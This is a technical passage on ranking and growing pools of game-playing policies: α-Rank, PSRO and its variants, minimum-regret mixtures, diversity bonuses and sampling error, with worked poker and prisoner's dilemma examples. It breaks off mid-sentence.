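4. With $n$ policies in the pool, the population moves from $\sigma$ to $\tau$ with probability $C_{\sigma\tau}=\rho_{\sigma\tau}/(n-1)$ per mutation, and otherwise stays at $\sigma$. These probabilities form the transition matrix $C$.
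5. The weights are the stationary distribution $\pi$, the only set of weights for which $\pi C=\pi$.

The number $\alpha$ controls how strongly payoffs influence copying. At $\alpha=0$ they have no influence, and every mutant takes over with probability $1/m$. In rock-paper-scissors with $m=50$ and $\alpha=0.1$, a mutant that beats the current policy takes over 18% of the time, while one that loses to it does so about once in 100,000 attempts. The odds between a takeover and its reverse are

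$$\frac{\rho_{\sigma\tau}}{\rho_{\tau\sigma}}=e^{(m-1)\alpha\Delta},$$

so a larger population also makes it harder for a worse policy to win by luck. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend starting with a small $\alpha$ and raising it until the ranking stops changing.

When $\alpha$ is very large, a better policy always takes over the population and a worse one never does. The possible takeovers form a graph, with an arrow from each policy to every policy that beats or ties with it. A sink component is a group of policies in which the arrows lead from any member to any other, but never out of the group. The population eventually enters a sink and stays there, so policies outside the sinks get no weight. Omidshafiei and colleagues call the random movement within a sink a Markov–Conley chain, after Charles Conley's theorem separating the parts of a dynamical system that recur from those it only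 passes through.

### Rock-paper-scissors with a copy

In a stationary distribution, the population leaves each policy as often as it arrives there. The factor $1/(n-1)$ is the same for every move and cancels. With large $\alpha$, ordinary rock-paper-scissors has the balance equations

$$\pi_R=\pi_S,\qquad \pi_P=\pi_R,\qquad \pi_S=\pi_P,$$

where the left side of each is the flow out and the right side the flow in. Every move therefore gets a weight of 1/3.

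Now add a second copy of scissors. Rock loses only to paper, as before, but paper loses to two policies. The copies tie, so each replaces the other with probability $1/m$:

$$\pi_R=\pi_{S_1}+\pi_{S_2},\qquad 2\pi_P=\pi_R,\qquad \Bigl(1+\tfrac1m\Bigr)\pi_{S_1}=\pi_P+\tfrac1m\,\pi_{S_2}.$$

The copies must have equal weights, so the terms in $1/m$ cancel. The weights are then 0.4 for rock, 0.2 for paper and 0.2 for each copy.

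Copying scissors therefore takes weight from paper and gives some of it to rock. Each policy in the pool is equally likely to appear as a mutant, so a second copy of scissors doubles the rate of mutants that can replace paper and halves the time the population spends at paper on each visit. With $c$ copies of scissors, paper's weight is $1/(2c+1)$, which is below 5% at ten copies. Maximum-entropy Nash would keep it at a third. If an agent cheats only paper, ten copies would lower its measured rate of cheating from 33% to under 5%, even though the agent and the kinds of partner are the same. An evaluator who knows which policies are copies can prevent this by dividing the rate at which each copy appears as a mutant by the number of copies. With two copies, this restores weights of a third for rock, a third for paper and a sixth for each copy of scissors.

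### One population or several

Games with different roles or more than two players need a version with one population per player. Its states are combinations of policies, and a mutation changes one player's policy at a time. Here $\Delta$ is that player's gain from switching while the others keep their policies,

$$\Delta=M^k(\tau,s_{-k})-M^k(\sigma,s_{-k}),$$

where $M^k$ is player $k$'s payoff and $s_{-k}$ the other players' policies. The gain is the same one that appears in the definition of regret. The single-population version compares a mutant's payoff with its opponent's, so it rewards winning the encounter. The multi-population version rewards earning more than before, whatever happens to the other player.

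In Bach or Stravinsky, the multi-population version puts half the weight on both players choosing Bach and half on both choosing Stravinsky. The evaluator gives each partner the total weight of the combinations in which it appears, which here produces an even split. This split is a good test of whether an agent can adapt to either convention, but it depends on an exact tie. If both players earned 0.1 more when both chose Stravinsky, the odds in its favour would be $e^{0.1(m-1)\alpha}$. With $m=50$ and $\alpha=1$, Stravinsky would get 99.3% of the weight, and a larger $\alpha$ would almost remove Bach from the test.

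The two versions can also rank reciprocators and defectors in opposite orders. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, always defect earns 14 against tit-for-tat, which earns 9. Always defect therefore takes over a single population, even though two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each and two defectors only 10. With two populations, a player who switches from mutual tit-for-tat to defection loses 16 points, while switching from mutual defection to tit-for-tat loses only 1. Mutual tit-for-tat is therefore much more stable, and the odds in its favour are $e^{15(m-1)\alpha}$.

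Adding an unconditional cooperator reverses the two-population result. Always cooperate earns 30 against tit-for-tat, the same as tit-for-tat does, so a population can drift from one to the other by chance. Once one population cooperates unconditionally, defection earns 50 for the other population and takes over there. The exploited population then gains by switching to defection too, and mutual defection is hard to leave. With $m=50$ and $\alpha=0.1$, mutual defection gets 96% of the weight and mutual tit-for-tat gets 3%. The table gives the results for large $\alpha$.

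| Policies in the pool | Single population | Two populations |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect, tit-for-tat | all weight on always defect | all weight on tit-for-tat |
| The same and always cooperate | all weight on always defect | all weight on always defect |

The unconditional cooperator never gets any weight, and no entry combines a defector with a reciprocator. Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) note in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* that multi-population α-Rank also puts all its weight on mutual defection in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

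### What the method keeps

α-Rank gives one distribution for any finite game, with any number of players. Computing it means solving linear equations, though their number grows quickly because there is one for each combination of policies. Omidshafiei and colleagues ranked all 256 combinations in a four-player poker game with four policies per player. The highest got only 8% of the weight, so many combinations stayed in play.

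α-Rank also gives positive weight to every policy in a cycle that the population cannot escape. Omidshafiei and colleagues applied it to ten agents for simulated two-against-two football, a game which contained many cycles. Six agents received positive weight, with scores from 0.04 to 0.42, including three that the agents' developers had not placed among the strongest.

Cycles deserve this treatment if learning agents end up in them, a question usually studied with replicator dynamics. *Preference graphs* (2025) argues that the sinks of the arrow diagram predict the long-run behaviour of these dynamics better than Nash equilibria do. In zero-sum games there is only one sink, and it fully determines where the dynamics end up. For games in general, Omidshafiei and colleagues prove that every region of a certain stable kind contains at least one sink.

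But a sink need not correspond to a smallest stable region. Biggar and Papadimitriou showed this in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (2025), disproving an earlier conjecture. *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) gives a three-player game in which no player can profitably leave a certain set of combinations, yet learners that start arbitrarily close to the set drift away from it. This can happen because the arrows show only who gains from a switch, while learning also depends on the size of the gain. Sinks that consist of a single cycle predict learning more reliably, since *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) proves that they attract replicator dynamics whatever the sizes of the payoffs. An α-Rank weight is therefore a reasonable forecast of where learners settle in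 some games and a poor one in others.

### What the method drops

The weights are often as concentrated as those of a Nash equilibrium. Omidshafiei and colleagues ranked seven versions of AlphaGo, and the most complete version got all the weight. They also ranked 56 snapshots of AlphaZero saved as it learned chess. Five snapshots shared 99% of the weight, all from the last 14% of training. An evaluator using these weights would learn almost nothing about how an agent treats a weaker player.

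Partial weights for weaker policies are available at lower values of $\alpha$, but the results then depend on the value chosen. Omidshafiei and colleagues show this with a biased version of rock-paper-scissors whose Nash weights are 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16. A game in which rock wins 1 point from scissors, paper wins 0.5 from rock and scissors wins 0.1 from paper has that equilibrium. With $m=50$, its α-Rank weights are:

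| $\alpha$ | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| very large | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

At $\alpha=1$, the population stays longest at paper because the policy that replaces it wins by only a small margin. When $\alpha$ is very large, any win is enough, so the margins don't matter. Omidshafiei and colleagues treat the large-$\alpha$ result as the proper ranking. That is sensible for a leaderboard, but it gives an evaluator no reason to expect an agent to meet paper a third of the time instead of two thirds.

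The same problem affects the claim that α-Rank avoids equilibrium selection. α-Rank always returns one answer, but in the prisoner's dilemma and Bach or Stravinsky that answer came from assumptions about mutation and copying. Those assumptions could be roughly right for a market in which firms copy whichever trading program earned most last month, but they have little to do with which customers call a helpline. The time a population of imitators spends at a policy measures only how hard that policy is to displace from the population.

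### Growing a pool with α-Rank

PSRO can use α-Rank as its meta-strategy solver, so that each new policy trains against the α-Rank mixture. Muller and colleagues found that this can go wrong with an ordinary best response. Their example is a symmetric zero-sum game with adjustable payoffs. With one choice of numbers, the row player's payoffs are:

| | A | B | C | D | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
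| **A** | 0 | −10 | 1 | 10 | −0.1 |
| **B** | 10 | 0 | −100 | 1 | −0.1 |
| **C** | −1 | 100 | 0 | −10 | −0.1 |
| **D** | −10 | −1 | 10 | 0 | −0.1 |
| **X** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

X beats everything by a small margin, so it gets all the α-Rank weight in the full game and is also the only Nash equilibrium. Suppose the pool starts with C. The best response to C is D, which takes all the weight. The best response to D is A, which again takes all the weight, and the best response to A is B. The four policies now form a sink, with these results:

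| | α-Rank weight | Payoff against the mixture | Share of the mixture it beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.3 | −2.8 | 0.3 |
| **B** | 0.4 | −16.9 | 0.4 |
| **C** | 0.2 | 38.7 | 0.4 |
| **D** | 0.1 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| **X** | not in pool | 0.1 | 1 |

(Muller and colleagues give weights of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which do not satisfy the balance equations, but they reach the same conclusion.) The best response is C, because it beats B by a huge margin. The pool already contains C, so the run stops without finding X. Double oracle, which weights by Nash equilibrium, would have found X.

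The mismatch arises because a best response counts the size of each win, while α-Rank with large $\alpha$ counts only whether a policy wins. Muller and colleagues therefore define a preference-based best response, which for a single population is the policy that beats the largest share of the mixture:

$$\arg\max_{\tau}\sum_i \pi_i\,\mathbf 1\bigl[M(\tau,s_i)>M(s_i,\tau)\bigr].$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the last table, the oracle picks X. With several populations, the oracle instead sums the weights of the combinations in which the player would gain by switching to $\tau$. It does this separately for each sink, so one round can add several policies per player.

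What Muller and colleagues could prove depends on the kind of game:

| Game | Response | What the finished pool contains |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, two players | ordinary | possibly nothing from the sink |
| Symmetric, two players | preference-based | all or part of the only sink |
| Several populations | ordinary | possibly nothing from any sink |
| Several populations | preference-based | possibly nothing from any sink |
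| Several populations | preference-based, new policies only | at least one whole sink |

The fourth row is based on a three-player game in which the highest-scoring response is already in the pool, so the run stops, even though a lower-scoring policy would have led to the sink. Requiring the oracle to return a new policy that improves on at least one combination with positive weight solves this problem.

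One whole sink can still be a poor partner pool. In Bach or Stravinsky and the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a run of this kind can stop with the same pools as double oracle. The Bach or Stravinsky pool has no partner who prefers Stravinsky, and the prisoner's dilemma pool has no reciprocator.

Training a preference-based response is also harder, because standard reinforcement learning maximises average payoff. Muller and colleagues show that the two goals coincide in symmetric two-player games where every result is a win or a loss. They generally do not coincide in negotiation, where the terms of a deal matter.

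### Random games and poker

To compare the two responses, Muller and colleagues generated a million random games of each size, with two to five players and up to 30 strategies per player. The largest games had more than 24 million strategy combinations. They ran each method ten times per game from random starting points and measured how much of the pool's sinks lay within sinks of the full game. In most cases the share was either above 95% or below 5%, so runs that failed usually failed almost completely. Preference-based responses did better at every size.

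The poker experiments instead used ordinary best responses, computed exactly, and varied only the meta-strategy solver. In Kuhn poker, each player gets one card and two chips, and the deck has one more card than there are players. Leduc poker adds a second betting round and a shared card. Muller and colleagues estimated each entry of the payoff table from 100 simulated games. They measured the sum of the players' regrets in the full game and averaged two runs per solver.

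In two-player Kuhn poker, α-Rank, exact Nash and projected replicator dynamics approached zero regret at about the same rate, and equal weights were slower. In two-player Leduc, α-Rank also reduced regret about as fast as exact Nash. It stayed competitive in Kuhn poker with more players, where Muller and colleagues had no exact Nash solver for comparison. In three-player Leduc, α-Rank reduced regret fastest, and equal weights beat projected replicator dynamics for many rounds.

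The last comparison may be unfair to projected replicator dynamics, because Muller and colleagues set its minimum-weight parameter $\gamma$ to $10^{-10}$, far below the 0.4 that had worked best for Lanctot and colleagues in Leduc. The experiments still show that α-Rank can guide PSRO towards low regret, which is evidence of solution coverage.

Solvers meant to increase diversity can fail to do so. Rectified Nash, for example, trains each new policy only against opponents that existing policies already beat. In two-player Kuhn poker, player 1 kept training against player 2's initial random policy and finding the same response. The pools grew, but the run found only five distinct policies. Rectified Nash was designed for symmetric games, and Kuhn poker is not symmetric. Even so, the number of policies in a pool is a poor measure of its range until the evaluator has removed repeats.

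### Joint policies in a colouring game

In *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, Koliou and Vouros (2025) applied α-Rank to a cooperative task. Two agents colour ten blocks on a grid, trying not to give neighbouring blocks the same colour, while the environment gradually reveals hidden blocks. Koliou and Vouros trained policies for eleven styles of play, such as a preference for warm colours or for blocks with many neighbours. Each policy learned without a partner. They then simulated 5,000 games for every pair of policies and ran the multi-population version of α-Rank with $m=100$.

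The top combination had a weight of 0.42 at $\alpha=2$ and nearly all the weight at $\alpha=10$. Its first player prefers warm colours and blocks with few neighbours, and its second prefers cool colours and blocks with many, so they seldom interfere with each other.

In Koliou and Vouros's payoff table, the combination that α-Rank ranks highest is also a Nash equilibrium, so the two methods agree on it. Koliou and Vouros argue that the methods disagree, because the combinations they identify as equilibria rank low. But one of those combinations is not an equilibrium, since the first player earns 3.15 and could earn 3.22 by switching styles.

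The table also shows that a tiny payoff difference can greatly change a pair's weight. Both players have the same styles and follow the same rules, so swapping their roles should not affect the weight. But with the top pair's roles swapped, the second player could gain 0.01 by switching styles, so the swapped pair is not an equilibrium and gets practically no weight at $\alpha=10$. Average payoffs in the table range from 3.06 to 3.24, and a difference of 0.01 could easily be noise in the simulations. Such a difference makes a switch about 7 times as likely as its reverse at $\alpha=2$, and about 20,000 times as likely at $\alpha=10$.

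The weights also changed with the grid layout. On two other layouts, different combinations ranked first at $\alpha=2$, with weights of 0.18 and 0.34. When Koliou and Vouros averaged the payoffs from all three layouts, a fourth combination ranked first, and the original one fell to sixth with a weight of 0.03.

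## Experiments in games small enough to solve exactly

In Kuhn poker and Leduc poker, a computer can go through every possible sequence of cards and bets to find an exact best response to any strategy. Researchers can therefore measure how much an opponent from outside a pool could win against mixtures of the pool's strategies. This shows how much the pool is missing, which researchers can't learn from payoffs among its own members. Almost all the experiments below use two-player zero-sum games. They measure solution coverage, and none tests how an agent treats its partners.

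### One pool, several verdicts

The MRCP is the mixture over a pool with the lowest regret in the full game. Wang and colleagues compared it with the pool's own equilibrium in a zero-sum game with 200 strategies and random payoffs between −1000 and 1000. They sampled thirty pools of 3 to 13 strategies. The average regret, summed over both players, was 222 for the MRCP and 470 for the equilibrium. In one pool of nine strategies, the MRCP had a regret of 17 and the equilibrium had a regret of 420. A mixture over that pool could therefore come close to solving the full game, although the pool's own equilibrium was easy to exploit.

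The equilibrium can even have the highest regret of any mixture of the pool's strategies. In an example from the 2021 version by Wang and colleagues, the pool holds strategies 1 and 2 of a three-strategy game. Strategy 2 beats strategy 1 by 1 point, so the pool's equilibrium is for both players to choose 2. Strategy 3, which is outside the pool, beats strategy 2 by 5 points but strategy 1 by only 2. The regret, summed over both players, is therefore 10 at the equilibrium and 4 when both choose 1, and every other mixture has a regret between those values.

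Because gaps can be this large, Wang and colleagues warn against judging each method by its own weights. Doing so reverses the conclusion in a zero-sum game with 100 strategies and whole-number payoffs from −10 to 10. Averaged over ten random starts, fictitious play judged by equal weights has lower regret for about thirty rounds than double oracle judged by its equilibrium. This early lead disappears when both pools are judged by the same rule. In a random game of the same kind, MRCP regret is also lower for double oracle.

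A poorly chosen common rule can also mislead. In Leduc poker, equal weights make double oracle's regret rise for much of the run, although the pool is not getting worse. Wang and colleagues suspect that the later strategies are very good at exploiting the current equilibrium but poor at poker in general. If so, an equal-weight test with a double oracle pool would largely measure how well an agent plays against strategies trained to beat other opponents.

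In Leduc poker, the measured advantage of projected replicator dynamics depends heavily on the rule used to set the evaluation weights. PSRO with projected replicator dynamics seems far better than double oracle when each method is evaluated with its own weights. The two differ little when both are evaluated with equilibrium weights, and PSRO has a small lead late in the run when both are evaluated with weights from projected replicator dynamics. Wang and colleagues trust the last comparison most because its weights had the lowest regret in the full game and so came closest to the MRCP.

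### Pools that certify themselves

In large games, researchers often measure regret only against policies that their own training runs produced. Wang and colleagues tested this shortcut in Leduc poker, where they could also compute exact best responses. They ran PSRO three times with each of three solvers: equilibrium, projected replicator dynamics and equal weights (fictitious play). Each run produced 150 strategies per player, for a total of 1,350 per player. Fictitious play's mixtures had clearly higher regret than the others when measured against exact best responses, but lower regret when measured against the 1,350 collected strategies. Wang and colleagues suggest that strategies trained against an equal mixture are hard for the other runs' strategies to exploit.

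Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki give an identity that shows what the shortcut leaves out. For a mixture $\sigma$ over a pool $X$,

$$\text{exploitability in the full game}=\text{exploitability within }X+\delta_1+\delta_2,$$

$$\delta_i=\max_{s\in S_i}u_i(s,\sigma_{-i})-\max_{s\in X_i}u_i(s,\sigma_{-i}).$$

Here $\delta_i$ is how much more player $i$'s best response earns when chosen from the full game instead of the pool. A meta-Nash has zero exploitability within its own pool by definition, so testing it against that pool always gives a perfect result. For example, in round 2 of the double oracle run on the three-strategy game, exploitability is 0 within the pool but 4 in the full game.

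Determining the exploitability of the chosen mixture requires searching the full game for responses to that mixture. Even if the pool contains every strategy of some full-game equilibrium, the mixture may weight them badly. If the search finds the two response values to within $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, their sum is accurate to within $\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2$.

Likewise, when no partner in the pool can exploit an evaluated agent, the evaluator has measured only the first term of the identity. To estimate the rest, they must train new responses against that agent. Enlarging the pool with more runs of the same kind may not be enough, since even 1,350 strategies produced the wrong ranking of the three methods.

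### Training against looser targets

*Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang and Wellman, 2023) introduced the solver that stops the equilibrium search early. It runs replicator dynamics from equal weights until the regret within the table falls to a threshold $\lambda$. In Leduc poker, every threshold in a wide range led to lower final regret than double oracle. A threshold of 0.35 worked best, and results worsened on either side of it. The solver also beat double oracle and fictitious play on sampled strategies from Hex, Connect Four, a small version of Go and misère tic-tac-toe, in which making a line loses. It also beat both methods in a general-sum game between a network's attacker and defender.

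Wang and Wellman attribute the improvement to the target's lower regret in the full game. A target that stops short of equilibrium has more regret within the table, but in their Leduc runs it had much less in the full game, so new policies trained against opponents with fewer obvious weaknesses.

Wang and Wellman got mixed results when they used the MRCP as the target, although it would seem to be the best choice because nothing else in the pool has lower regret. In Kuhn poker it was slightly faster than double oracle from three of four starting points, but in Blotto it was slower. The problem is that the MRCP may hardly change when a strategy joins the pool, so each round adds a similar response to nearly the same target.

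They illustrate this with a symmetric general-sum game of 1,000 strategies. The only good outcome is for both players to choose strategy 1000, which gives each a payoff of 100. Starting from strategy 1, the pool holds strategies 1 and 2 after one round. The table shows what each target would add next, leaving out responses already in the pool.

| Target | Regret in the full game | Next strategy added |
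|---|---|---|
| MRCP (practically all on strategy 1) | 0.022 | 500 |
| Half on strategy 1, half on strategy 2 | 0.149 | 1000 |
| Equilibrium of the pool (all on strategy 2) | 0.2 | 3 |

When the target is the equilibrium, the responses begin to move up one strategy at a time. The MRCP target adds strategy 500, which doesn't change the MRCP, so the next response is similar. The even mixture leads straight to the solution because strategy 1000 does fairly well against strategy 2 and not badly against strategy 1, but the resulting pool has only three members. A method that explores well by this standard may therefore leave an evaluator with very few partners.

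### When exploitability rises during a run

Researchers usually stop large runs long before they converge, so the quality of the intermediate mixtures matters. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, show how double oracle can get worse with a game whose row payoffs are:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| **3** | 0 | 2 | 0 |

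Both players start with strategy 1. Strategy 2 wins 1 point from it, so exploitability, summed over both players, is 2. Once both pools hold strategies 1 and 2, the equilibrium puts all the weight on strategy 2. Strategy 3 wins 2 points from strategy 2, so exploitability rises to 4. In a nine-strategy version with larger payoffs for later strategies, exploitability rises in every round except the last.

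Their alternative, anytime double oracle, trains against the MRCP, which here puts two thirds of the weight on strategy 1 and one third on strategy 2. No response to this mix earns more than 2/3, so exploitability falls to 4/3. Exploitability can never rise from one round to the next, because adding strategies to the pool can't increase the MRCP's regret. A linear program finds the MRCP in a small two-player zero-sum game.

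In the same example, strategies 2 and 3 both earn 2/3 against the mixture. If the oracle returns strategy 2, which the pool already has, the run stops at 4/3. McAleer and colleagues therefore require each response to be new, and acknowledge that this could be difficult when reinforcement learning supplies the responses.

Anytime PSRO is the version for larger games. A learner trains continuously against the opponent's mixture, while the mixture shifts weight towards the policies that do best against the learner. At the end of the round, the learner joins the pool. In *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2024) prove that if the learner is always an exact best response and each mixture is accurate to within $\epsilon$, exploitability never rises by more than $2\epsilon$ between rounds. The guarantee does not hold with neural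 networks, but in Leduc poker the exploitability curves were still smoother than PSRO's. In a game with continuous actions, PSRO needed about five million episodes just to become as hard to exploit as a random starting policy, and Anytime PSRO was less exploitable than PSRO throughout.

Both methods still add one deterministic policy at a time, which is slow when the solution needs a mixture of many. *Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors with six strategies in a circle, each of which beats the one before it and loses to the one after. Starting from strategy 1, double oracle adds 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn. These five are enough, because an even mixture of 1, 3 and 5 is already an equilibrium, although McAleer and colleagues write that such methods must add all six. A single policy that randomised evenly would solve the game in one step.

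Self-Play PSRO tries to approximate such a policy. Besides the usual best response, it trains a second policy against the opponent's current best response and adds that policy's average over training to the population. The second policy learns from games that the method plays anyway, so it needs extra computation but no extra simulation. In Leduc poker, small versions of Battleship and Goofspiel, and four rounds of rock-paper-scissors, exploitability fell much faster than with Anytime PSRO, but then tended to level off at a higher value and sometimes rose slightly. McAleer and colleagues address this by switching to Anytime PSRO partway through, though they have no principled rule for when to switch.

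A policy that combines several kinds of play is efficient for solving a game but less convenient for testing, because the evaluator can't separately score how the agent behaves towards each one.

### Rewarding diverse payoffs

Other variants are designed to make new policies different from the ones already in the pool. Rectified Nash, which Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues introduced in 2019, does this by changing which opponents a policy trains against. Most later methods add a diversity bonus to the payoff that a new policy maximises.

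Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) present the main measures together in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*. Let $M$ be the table of one player's payoffs, with that player's policies as rows and the opponent's as columns, and let $p$ and $q$ be the players' equilibrium weights.

| Measure | Formula | What increases it |
|---|---|---|
| Rectified Nash | $p^{\top}\lfloor M\rfloor_+\,q$ | equilibrium policies that beat one another |
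| Determinantal | $\mathrm{Tr}\bigl(I-(MM^{\top}+I)^{-1}\bigr)$ | rows that are large and point in different directions |
| Response diversity | $\min_{\beta}\lVert M^{\top}\beta-m\rVert$ | a new row far from every mixture of the old ones |

In the first formula, $\lfloor M\rfloor_+$ replaces negative payoffs with zero. In the last formula, $m$ lists the new policy's payoffs against the opponent's pool, and $\beta$ ranges over mixtures of existing policies. In 2021, Perez-Nieves and colleagues introduced the determinantal measure, and Liu, Jia and colleagues introduced response diversity. A general formula from 2022, $\sum_m f(\lambda_m)$, covers several such measures through different choices of the function $f$, where the $\lambda_m$ are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between policies.

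Rock-paper-scissors shows how the three diversity measures differ. When both players' pools hold rock and paper, rectified Nash gives a diversity of 0, because the equilibrium uses only paper. When the pools hold all three moves, it gives 1/3. The determinantal measure rises from 1 to 1.5 when both players add scissors. It rises again, to 1.67, if they add a second copy of scissors, so it rewards duplication. Response diversity gives scissors a score of 2.12 when the pools hold rock and paper, and correctly gives an exact copy 0.

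A pool scores higher on all three measures when it covers a wider range of payoffs. Yao and colleagues call this range the gamescape, the set of payoff rows that mixtures over the pool can produce against the opponent's current pool. They prove that a larger gamescape is neither sufficient nor necessary for a pool to be closer to equilibrium.

Adding a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors makes the reason easy to see. The new move, forfeit, loses 2 points to every other move. Suppose the opponent's pool contains only rock:

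| Pool | Range of payoffs against rock | Lowest possible loss to the best opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| Paper, forfeit | −2 to 1 | 1 |
| Paper, scissors | −1 to 1 | 1/3 |

The second pool has the widest range and is the easiest to exploit. Adding rock to the first pool produces the third and solves the game without widening the range. Yao and colleagues warn that payoff bonuses can encourage a policy to lose on purpose, since unusual losses count as diversity.

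Forfeit is strictly dominated, so plain best-response training would never add it. An evaluator who wants partners that play such strategies could get some by adding a bonus to the payoff, but would have little control over which ones appear.

### Rewarding diverse policies

Yao and colleagues' own method, Policy Space Diversity PSRO, compares what policies do instead of what they earn. Each new policy solves

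$$\arg\max_{\pi}\Bigl\{u_i(\pi,\sigma_{-i})+\lambda\min_{\bar\pi}\mathbb E_{s}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(s)\,\|\,\bar\pi(s)\bigr)\bigr]\Bigr\},$$

where $\bar\pi$ ranges over all mixtures of the player's existing policies. The KL divergence measures how much two policies' action probabilities differ in situation $s$. It is zero when they are the same. The bonus is thus the new policy's average distance from the nearest mixture that the pool can already produce, and $\lambda$ sets its importance.

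Enlarging the set of possible mixtures never takes a pool further from equilibrium, but the same is true of adding any policy, even one that always forfeits. Yao and colleagues prove the stronger result that when the method can no longer enlarge the set, the pool contains an equilibrium, whereas rectified Nash can stop before the pool contains one.

Over five runs per method, Policy Space Diversity PSRO had lower exploitability and lower MRCP regret than the alternatives in Leduc poker and on a table of 888 StarCraft policies. In eight-card Goofspiel, a game in which players bid for prizes, its final mixtures won 58% of games against ordinary PSRO, 63% against a parallel version and 64% against rectified Nash. Rectified Nash won only 39% of its games against ordinary PSRO.

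Later results are less favourable. Zhang and colleagues compared many variants in 13-card Goofspiel, giving each the same number of training steps and averaging four runs. They judged every pool by the MRCP's regret, averaged over the two players, so differences in the reported weights could not affect the comparison. The game is too large to compute regret exactly, so they estimated each value with a long separate search.

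| Method | After 19 million steps | After 154 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| PSRO, equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.193 |
| The same with diversity bonus | 0.670 | 0.211 |
| PSRO, α-Rank | 0.459 | 0.178 |
| The same with diversity bonus | 0.599 | 0.160 |
| PSRO, projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.366 |
| The same with diversity bonus | 0.739 | 0.309 |
| PSRO, equal weights | 0.500 | 0.230 |
| The same with diversity bonus | 0.554 | 0.149 |
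| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.191 |
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.046 |

The diversity bonus from Policy Space Diversity PSRO slowed early progress with all four solvers. By the end it had clearly helped with equal weights and projected replicator dynamics, but made little difference with the other two. Anytime PSRO was well ahead of PSRO with equilibrium weights early on and level with it at the end. McAleer and colleagues judged each method by its own mixture, so part of the advantage they found for Anytime PSRO may have come from better weights on pools of similar quality.

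Global PSRO, Zhang and colleagues' method of trying several candidates and keeping the one that most improves the pool, did best by a wide margin. It also beat the other solvers in Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, but not in Kuhn poker, where a small pool's equilibrium soon comes close to the full game's. Choosing at random among the same candidates lost much of the gain, so that part of the gain came from testing what each candidate would contribute, not just from having varied candidates.

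### Diverse payoffs and diverse conduct

*Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) divides diversity bonuses into response diversity and behavioural diversity. It favours the behavioural kind for better convergence, because that kind doesn't treat different policies as the same. The distinction matters even more for a test of conduct, since response diversity gives no bonus for adding the threatening negotiator to a pool that already has the courteous one if their deals are identical, as they are here.

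Measures of behaviour can also miss differences between policies, because they depend on the situations in which the policies are compared. In their experiments, Yao and colleagues took these situations from games against the current training opponents. Suppose double oracle has collected always cooperate and always defect in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma. All the weight is now on always defect, so new policies meet only defectors. Tit-for-tat cooperates once and then defects for nine rounds. A policy that cooperates once and then defects whatever happens makes the same moves. Both earn 9 points and the same bonus, so nothing in the method favours adding tit-for-tat over the other policy.

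Yao and colleagues mention a setting that would distinguish the two policies, though they did not use it in their experiments. In this setting, one partner determines the payoff and another, which could play at random, generates the situations for the bonus. A random partner sometimes cooperates after the first round, and tit-for-tat then cooperates in return while the other policy keeps defecting.

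Even then, the bonus weights all differences in action equally. Two language models that make the same threat in different words would count as diverse, while a single false statement in a long and otherwise identical conversation would barely increase the bonus. An evaluator who wants partners that differ in honesty or retaliation has to measure those traits directly and reward differences in them.

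## Sampling error, imperfect best responses and computing cost

A real PSRO run departs from the theory in three ways. Its payoffs are averages over a limited number of games, its oracle may fail to find the best response, and it usually stops when the budget runs out. The three-strategy game from the double oracle example shows how each of these can harm the result. In that game, strategy 2 beats strategy 1 by 0.1, strategy 3 beats strategy 1 by 3, and strategy 2 beats strategy 3 by 2.

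| What goes wrong | Pool | Weights | Apparent regret | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 2, 3 | all on 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampling error reverses the result between 1 and 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.39 on 1, 0.59 on 2, 0.02 on 3 | 0 | 0.08 |
| The oracle misses strategy 2 | 1, 3 | all on 3 | 0 | 2 |
| The run stops after one round | 1, 3 | all on 3 | unknown | 2 |

Sampling error leaves this pool complete, and the weights, though wrong, are still close to an equilibrium. But an agent that always plays strategy 3 now scores 0 instead of −2. Stopping the run early produces the same pool as using an oracle that misses strategy 2. An analyst who stops early knows that the run is unfinished, but when the oracle misses strategy 2, the run seems to have converged.

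Sampling error can also end a run too soon. When every strategy is allowed in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the run that starts from tit-for-tat adds policies that each defect one round earlier than the last and gain 2 points on a scale from 0 to 50. If the policies acted with some randomness, an analyst could need about 5,500 games per payoff to be sure of such a gain. An analyst who mistook the gain for noise would stop the run before it reached constant defection.

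### How many games a payoff table needs

*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) proves that if every payoff in the table is within $\epsilon$ of its true value, a Nash equilibrium of the table has a regret of at most $2\epsilon$ in the game with the same policies and exact payoffs. The bound is $2\epsilon$ because the table may overstate a player's equilibrium payoff by up to $\epsilon$ and understate the payoff from switching by up to $\epsilon$.

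Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives the number of games needed. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the table has $N$ of them, then

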